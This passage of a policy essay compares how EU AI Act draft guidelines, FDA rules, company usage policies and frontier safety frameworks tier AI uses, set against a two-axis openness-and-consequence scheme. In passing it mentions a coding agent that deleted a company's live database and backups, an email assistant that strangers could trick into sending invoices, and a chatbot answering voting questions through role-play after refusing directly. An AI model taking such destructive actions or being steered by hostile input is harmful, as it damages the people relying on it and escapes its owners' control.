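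If the tool in (c) renews prescriptions by itself, it fails the third test. If it only recommends a decision to a doctor and shows the relevant records and guidelines, it might pass all four. As with the IMDRF matrix, both versions could use the same model.

The fourth test is the most useful idea here for other fields, because it depends on whether the person can check the advice. It is also difficult for a language model to meet in substance, because the reasoning it writes may not be how it reached its answer. A doctor can check a quoted laboratory result against the record, and can do so much more reliably than they can check a paragraph of reasoning.

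Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that gives a doctor a single diagnosis or treatment, the National Law Review reports. This seems sensible when only one treatment is appropriate, but a single answer may also encourage automation bias.

The form of the input matters in the first test, but in a different way from the openness axis. A program that reads a heart trace fails even if the trace comes straight from a hospital machine, and a program that reads free text can pass even if a stranger wrote some of it.

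### Company usage policies

AI companies also set conditions on how customers may use their models. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 lists high-risk uses in areas such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing. When a product in one of these areas gives its output directly to consumers, a qualified professional must review the content first, and the business must disclose that it used AI. These conditions don't apply to products that businesses sell to each other.

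OpenAI's October 2025 policy has a similar list. It forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, or providing tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement from a licensed professional.

These policies apply to deployers even in countries with no AI law, and a company can update them in weeks. But they are contract terms, and the company that enforces them earns money from the customer. It also may not know what the customer is doing. In (c), the developer could see exactly the same questionnaires whether a careful doctor was checking or nobody was.

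Under company rules, as under the laws, the extra conditions depend on the area and the decision. A clinic that added a free-text box to its questionnaire would still need the same professional review.

### Capability levels grade the model

The largest AI companies also publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks grade a model by its capabilities, regardless of how it is used.

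OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, it added filters against requests for help with certain weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

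All four example uses share one model, so they have the same capability level. If that level is high, the landlord's repair tool in (a) gets filters against weapons requests that its menus could never produce. But a small, old model below every threshold could still renew the wrong drug and kill a patient.

Neither result is a fault in the frameworks, because they address what a determined person could do with the model through whatever access is easiest. In effect, they assume the highest openness. A deployer can't protect the model's files from theft or stop another deployer's customers from asking about weapons. The developer can do both, but it can't know whether a particular clinic has a doctor checking renewals.

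### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What decides the tier | What the higher tier requires | Does openness affect the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Product type or listed use | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, security | No, though security duties cover hostile input |
| EU ban on sexual images | Purpose, or what users can foreseeably produce | The provider may not sell the system | Partly, through foreseeable misuse |
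| Canada's directive | Questionnaire score | Expert review, notice, a human decision, senior approval | Slightly |
| US federal agencies | Principal basis for a significant decision | Testing, monitoring, human oversight, appeals | No |
| South Korea | Significant effect in a listed area | Risk management, explanation, human supervision | No |
| Colorado | Material influence on a decision in a covered domain | Notice, records, human review | No |
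| FDA exemption | Type of data, who receives the advice, whether they can check it | Regulation as a device if any test fails | No, apart from images and signals |
| Company usage policies | Area of use, and sometimes the audience | Professional review, disclosure | No |
| Frontier safety frameworks | The model's capabilities | Filters, protection against theft | No, since they assume open access |

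### The case for tiers by domain

It would be easy to treat the last column as a list of mistakes, but lawmakers have good reasons to sort uses by domain.

One argument for listing uses in law is predictability. A company that plans to sell CV-sorting software in Europe can find out that it is high-risk before writing any code. Under the two-axis scheme, three reasonable assessors could put the landlord's repair tool in three different classes. That may be tolerable inside one company, but a law that can lead to a large fine needs a clearer boundary. Recent legal changes weaken this argument somewhat. Colorado repealed its first law about six weeks before it was due to start, and the EU moved its date for listed uses by 16 months, although its list of uses has been much steadier than its timetable.

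Domain tiers are also easier to check than input openness. An inspector can learn what a product is for by reading its instructions, contracts and advertisements. To grade the openness of the email assistant in (d), the inspector would have to trace everyone who could put text in front of the model. But the provider writes most of the documents, so it has some control over what the inspector finds.

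The most persuasive reason for domain tiers is that they protect people whose losses look small on an engineering scale. Suppose a hiring tool accepts only fixed fields from the employer's own form and ranks people lower if they have taken a career break. Its input openness is low, and an engineer might call the loss of one interview per applicant limited harm, so the tool could end up in class 2. The AI Act puts it in the high-risk tier because access to work matters and because a rejected applicant can't easily discover the pattern.

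Canada and Colorado also require notice, which the two-axis scheme's illustrative safeguards don't include. From class 2 upwards, those safeguards include a way to complain, but an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked the CVs has little reason to use it.

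## Where do legal tiers misfire for language models?

Sorting AI by purpose works best for software with a single purpose, such as a program that ranks CVs. A language model may have hundreds of purposes, or do serious harm while serving a purpose that lawmakers didn't list. Its legal tier can therefore be too low, too high or impossible to determine. Most of the examples come from the EU, whose AI Act has the most detailed tiers.

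### A chatbot sold for everything

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider of a general chatbot might say only that it helps people get things done. One customer might use it to plan a holiday and another to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers systems that providers present as broadly useful. If the provider doesn't consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as intended and the system as high-risk, especially when the system is capable of such uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them. Forbidding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples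 or marketing encourage them.

In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The firm adds that the presumption may be hard to rebut, because many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or decisions by public bodies.

Suppose a company sells an assistant like the one in (d) for "all your office work". Some inboxes contain job applications, and the assistant could rank them, so it would be high-risk. It would stay high-risk even if the company removed all its tools so that it could only display text. If the company instead sold it for scheduling and correspondence, and stated everywhere that customers must not use it to assess people, it would probably no longer be high-risk, even though a stranger could still trick it into sending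 out the owner's invoices.

There is still a good case for paragraph 12. Without it, a provider could advertise to recruiters and disclaim recruitment in the small print. An applicant who is ranked last loses the job whether a general chatbot or specialised software did the ranking. The provider profits from the product's breadth, and can test or block a use more easily than thousands of customers can. The rule also resembles the range-of-tasks part of input openness, because a provider that invites every kind of request is responsible for more of them.

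The legal reasoning is less secure. The Commission says that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet in paragraph 12 it infers intention partly from what is foreseeable. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A provider whose intended purpose includes hiring, exam marking and credit scoring can't test all these uses thoroughly. It may prefer to exclude some of them in every brochure, which doesn't change what the chatbot will do. Nannini and colleagues offer sounder advice, suggesting that companies selling general-purpose agents restrict high-risk uses technically as well as by contract, or design for the most demanding tier they can foresee.

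A customer who uses a model for a purpose the provider has clearly excluded may take on the provider's legal duties. For example, if an office manager at a small firm pastes thirty CVs into a chatbot, the firm could acquire obligations written for software companies, probably without anyone there knowing.

The Commission's consultation on the draft closed in July 2026. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by EPD, a European network of pro-democracy organisations, expected final guidelines by the end of the year. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so paragraph 12 may still change.

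### Election questions and human review

For elections, the draft lets a system's answers affect its tier. AI intended to influence votes is high-risk, but the European Commission would exclude a general chatbot with sufficient safeguards, such as one that clearly declines to give voting advice, or one that offers only neutral facts like polling times and links to candidates' websites.

EPD infers that a general chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voting-advice tool, and asks the Commission to state this openly and explain which safeguards are sufficient. The second request matters more, because a chatbot may decline a direct question about whom to vote for and then answer it in a role-play. The draft gives no failure rate that a provider could test against.

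The election rule also depends on a system's intended purpose rather than its effect. A recommendation feed that shifts the opinions of millions of people is outside the high-risk tier if it isn't meant to influence votes, while an AI quiz that matches a few thousand voters to parties is inside it.

Human review alone does not change a system's tier because, the Commission argues, a reviewer can't alter the system's purpose. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the AI does a minor task, such as preparing material for someone else's assessment. A tool that shows an official the laws relevant to a benefit claim may qualify for an exemption, but one that recommends granting the claim does not, even if the official makes the final decision.

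The Commission's position is stricter than the two-axis scheme, under which a well-tested human check can lower the class by one. That position is easy to defend, given how often trained doctors followed the deliberate errors in ChatGPT's output. But it puts a provider with an excellent review process in the same tier as one whose reviewers approve outputs without checking them.

### Agents that choose their tools while running

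A provider has to settle a system's tier before selling it, but an agent chooses its actions afterwards. Suppose the owner of (d) tells the assistant to handle applications for a bookkeeping job. It opens forty CVs, invites five people to interviews and rejects the rest. Without any change to its software, the assistant does the work of a high-risk recruitment system for ten minutes, then goes on to book a train.

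Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent's legal position depends on its domain, its actions and whose rights it affects, not on its technology. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties, even if both use the same model and the same kind of tools.

The European Commission would assess linked agents together if their combined actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. This stops a provider from avoiding the high-risk tier by splitting recruitment into steps that each look harmless. The test still requires someone to have intended the system for recruitment. If the provider sold the assistant for any use, paragraph 12 treats recruitment as intended. If the provider sold it only for correspondence, an owner who tells it in one sentence to handle recruitment may have changed its purpose.

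A high-risk agent has a further problem. Its provider must assess it against the Act's requirements before sale, and assess it again after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- The agent chooses from a list of tools that the provider documented and tested. This is not a modification.
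- The agent keeps training on data from its use. This may be a modification if the provider didn't plan and test for it.
- The agent combines tools in ways nobody expected, or builds up memories that gradually change its behaviour. This is the hardest case, because the provider may not notice the change.

They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This follows fairly directly, because a provider can't show that an agent is still within its tested limits without a record of what changed. They recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, and reassessing the agent when its behaviour moves too far from what was originally tested. Providers have until at least December 2027 to comply.

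Nannini and colleagues also propose choosing the level of human oversight for each action just before the agent takes it. This resembles the way Dayos sorts IT tickets, and it fits an agent better than a single tier does. In the bookkeeping example, the assistant could open the CVs by itself but would have to stop before rejecting anyone.

### Serious harms that nobody listed

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's lowest tier as a residual category. A system falls into this tier because lawmakers didn't put it in another one, so its placement doesn't mean that anyone has examined it and found it safe.

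Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are the most troubling example. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT before his suicide. Filing a lawsuit doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death, but these cases make the harm credible enough to count in grading the use.

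Companionship isn't on the Act's high-risk list. Emotion recognition is, but only when it relies on biometric data. The European Commission counts the way someone types as biometric, but not the tone of the text, so a chatbot that detects loneliness from a user's words probably falls outside the category. The Act bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in seriously harmful ways, so a companion chatbot might be illegal. If it isn't, the Act mainly requires that users be told it is an AI.

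Medical advice can fall outside the high-risk tier in a different way. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, developed paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

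EU medical device law applies to software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose. According to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, the Commission has confirmed that the AI Act doesn't extend such laws to products they don't already cover. A general chatbot's medical answers therefore don't make it high-risk if its maker disclaims medical use, however many people rely on them. Under paragraph 12, it might still be high-risk because someone could use it to rank job applicants. Its provider would then have to manage health risks too, even though the medical answers weren't the reason for the classification.

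Agents that can destroy data are often in the lower tiers too. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database and backups left rental businesses without their reservations. In Nannini and colleagues' table of agent types, coding agents are subject to transparency duties, and to other EU rules if their code goes into certain products, but they are not classified as high-risk.

The table has no high-risk trigger for personal assistants that manage email either. A draft European cybersecurity standard uses such an assistant as an example and advises giving it permission to read mail but not to send or delete it, which is exactly the restriction that (d) needs. But the standard is meant to help providers of high-risk systems comply, so the provider of an ordinary email assistant could ignore it.

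A defender of the Act could reply that its high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and that a company that loses a database can sue. Other laws also apply in the lower tiers, such as data protection law, which covers the contents of the inbox in (d). This reply is fair for PocketOS but weak for a teenager who depends on a companion chatbot.

### Nearly harmless tools in listed areas

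The Act exempts some minor tools in high-risk areas, but Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect. A tool that meets none of the exemption's four conditions can't qualify on other evidence that it is safe, because the European Commission allows no separate assessment of the actual risk.

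The table adapts some of the Commission's examples.

| May be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|
| Filing visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling the same documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Flagging unusual recruitment decisions for a quality check | Doing this while also evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |

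Suppose an employer receives 60 job applications and uses a tool to sort them by completeness. Staff read all 60, starting with the most complete. Because the tool ranks the applications, it would probably be classified as high-risk, although the worst likely result is that a tired recruiter pays less attention to the last few.

If another employer receives 6,000 applications and staff stop reading after 500, the same tool determines which applicants they consider. DLA Piper notes that a hiring tool's tier depends on how much it influences decisions in practice. But the provider has to choose the tier before any customer has used the tool, and it may sell to both employers. A blunt rule is reasonable when the provider can't tell the harmless uses from the harmful ones.

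The duties for listed uses haven't started, so it is too early to know whether they will make harmless tools disappear.

### How well can people classify systems in practice?

In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk but couldn't decide about the other 40%, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since lawmakers later changed the Act's text and exemptions.

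In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped news reports into 54,386 AI incidents. For 2,285 of these, a language model proposed labels, including one of the Act's four tiers, and experts reviewed them. When given five news summaries of an incident, several models matched the expert-reviewed tier only 50% to 54% of the time, but they correctly judged whether the problem arose before or after the system's launch 91% to 94% of the time. Extra training on the reviewed labels made one model slightly better at choosing the tier and another slightly worse.

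Written scenarios are easier to classify than news stories. The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of relevant cases it found, and 1 is perfect. The two studies used different measures and models, but the gap between their results is large. A likely reason is that a scenario states what a system is for, while a news story concentrates on what went wrong.

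This result is awkward for anyone deciding how to protect people, because the Act's tiers may be clearer on paper than after an accident. Zhang and colleagues warn that their labels aren't legal judgements, so the dataset can't show how many serious incidents came from systems in the lower legal tiers.

### The incentive to classify low

Providers usually classify their own systems, and a lower tier costs them less. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that the Act's categories are inflexible and that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny.

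A little arithmetic shows the temptation. Suppose full compliance costs €300,000, and the fine for a false classification would be €2 million. A provider that cares only about money gains by classifying low if the chance of a fine is below

300,000 / 2,000,000 = 15%.

The Act has some protection against this. A provider must register any exemption it claims. The European Commission notes that national authorities can also check the classification and fine a provider that chose a low tier to avoid the Act's duties.

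A provider can avoid registering an exemption by arguing that its product was never on the list. For example, it can sell a "document assistant" without mentioning hiring and let customers find out that it ranks CVs well. Paragraph 12 makes this harder for products with broad marketing, which may be its most useful effect.

The two-axis scheme has the same conflict of interest, because a deployer grades its own use. No authority checks the grade or imposes fines. The scheme's only advantage is that some of the evidence is harder to reword. For example, an assessor can read the list of permissions on the email assistant's account instead of relying on the brochure.

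### The same cases under the two-axis scheme

The table compares the likely EU tier with the illustrative class. The EU column assumes that the draft guidelines are adopted unchanged and that every product except the general chatbot has a narrow stated purpose.

| Case | EU tier | Two-axis class | Better placed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot sold for any task | High-risk | 4 (openness high, consequence high) | Neither |
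| Email assistant (d) | Transparency duties | 4 (openness high, consequence high) | Two-axis scheme |
| Coding agent that can delete live data | Transparency duties | 3 or 4 (consequence high) | Two-axis scheme |
| Wellness chatbot, not a medical device, that people often ask about symptoms | Transparency duties | 4 (openness high, consequence high) | Two-axis scheme |
| Tool that sets the reading order for 60 applications | High-risk | 2 (openness high, consequence low) | Two-axis scheme |
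| Hiring tool with fixed fields that marks down career breaks | High-risk | 2 (openness low, consequence medium) | EU tier |
| AI quiz that recommends a party | High-risk | 1 or 2 (openness low) | EU tier |
| Companion chatbot | Transparency duties | 2 or 4 (openness high) | Neither |

The scheme works best for agents, because it classifies them partly by what they can delete or send. The coding agent is in class 3 if it reads only its own company's code and instructions, and in class 4 if it also reads web pages or bug reports from strangers. Even class 3 requires least privilege and a way to undo changes, both of which would have been relevant at PocketOS.

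This comparison makes the scheme look somewhat better than it is, because anyone who grades a coding agent now knows that one has deleted a company's database. An assessor in 2024 might have thought of a coding agent as a tool for suggesting code and given it a lower grade.

The scheme does not improve on legal tiers for general chatbots. Anyone can ask a general chatbot anything, and people regularly base medical and legal decisions on its answers, so input openness and consequence are both high. That puts it in the top class, much as it falls in the top legal tier. Either way, the provider still has to find out which of its thousands of uses need attention.

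The scheme clearly fails on the hiring tool from the previous section. One lost interview looks like limited harm, but the harm is serious when many employers buy the same tool and someone with a career break can't get an interview anywhere. An assessor who counted this as a loss of rights would choose high consequence and class 3, but the scheme doesn't prompt anyone to look for it. Lawmakers put hiring on a list, so nobody has to notice the pattern first. The party quiz is similar because it harms the election without harming any single voter much.

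Part of the problem with the companion chatbot is that the scheme defines consequence as the worst credible harm from a wrong output or action. An assessor who imagines a reply that encourages suicide chooses class 4, while one who reads a hundred ordinary conversations may find only kind, harmless replies and choose class 2. But a lonely person could come to depend on the chatbot and gradually withdraw from friends without receiving a reply that a reviewer would mark as wrong.

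Class 4 wouldn't help much with dependence either. Its safeguards include tests by attackers and approval before irreversible steps, but dependence builds up over months of ordinary use. The company could learn more by checking how many hours a day each user spends talking to the companion and whether that number is rising. Neither class 4 nor the Act's transparency duties would require this check.
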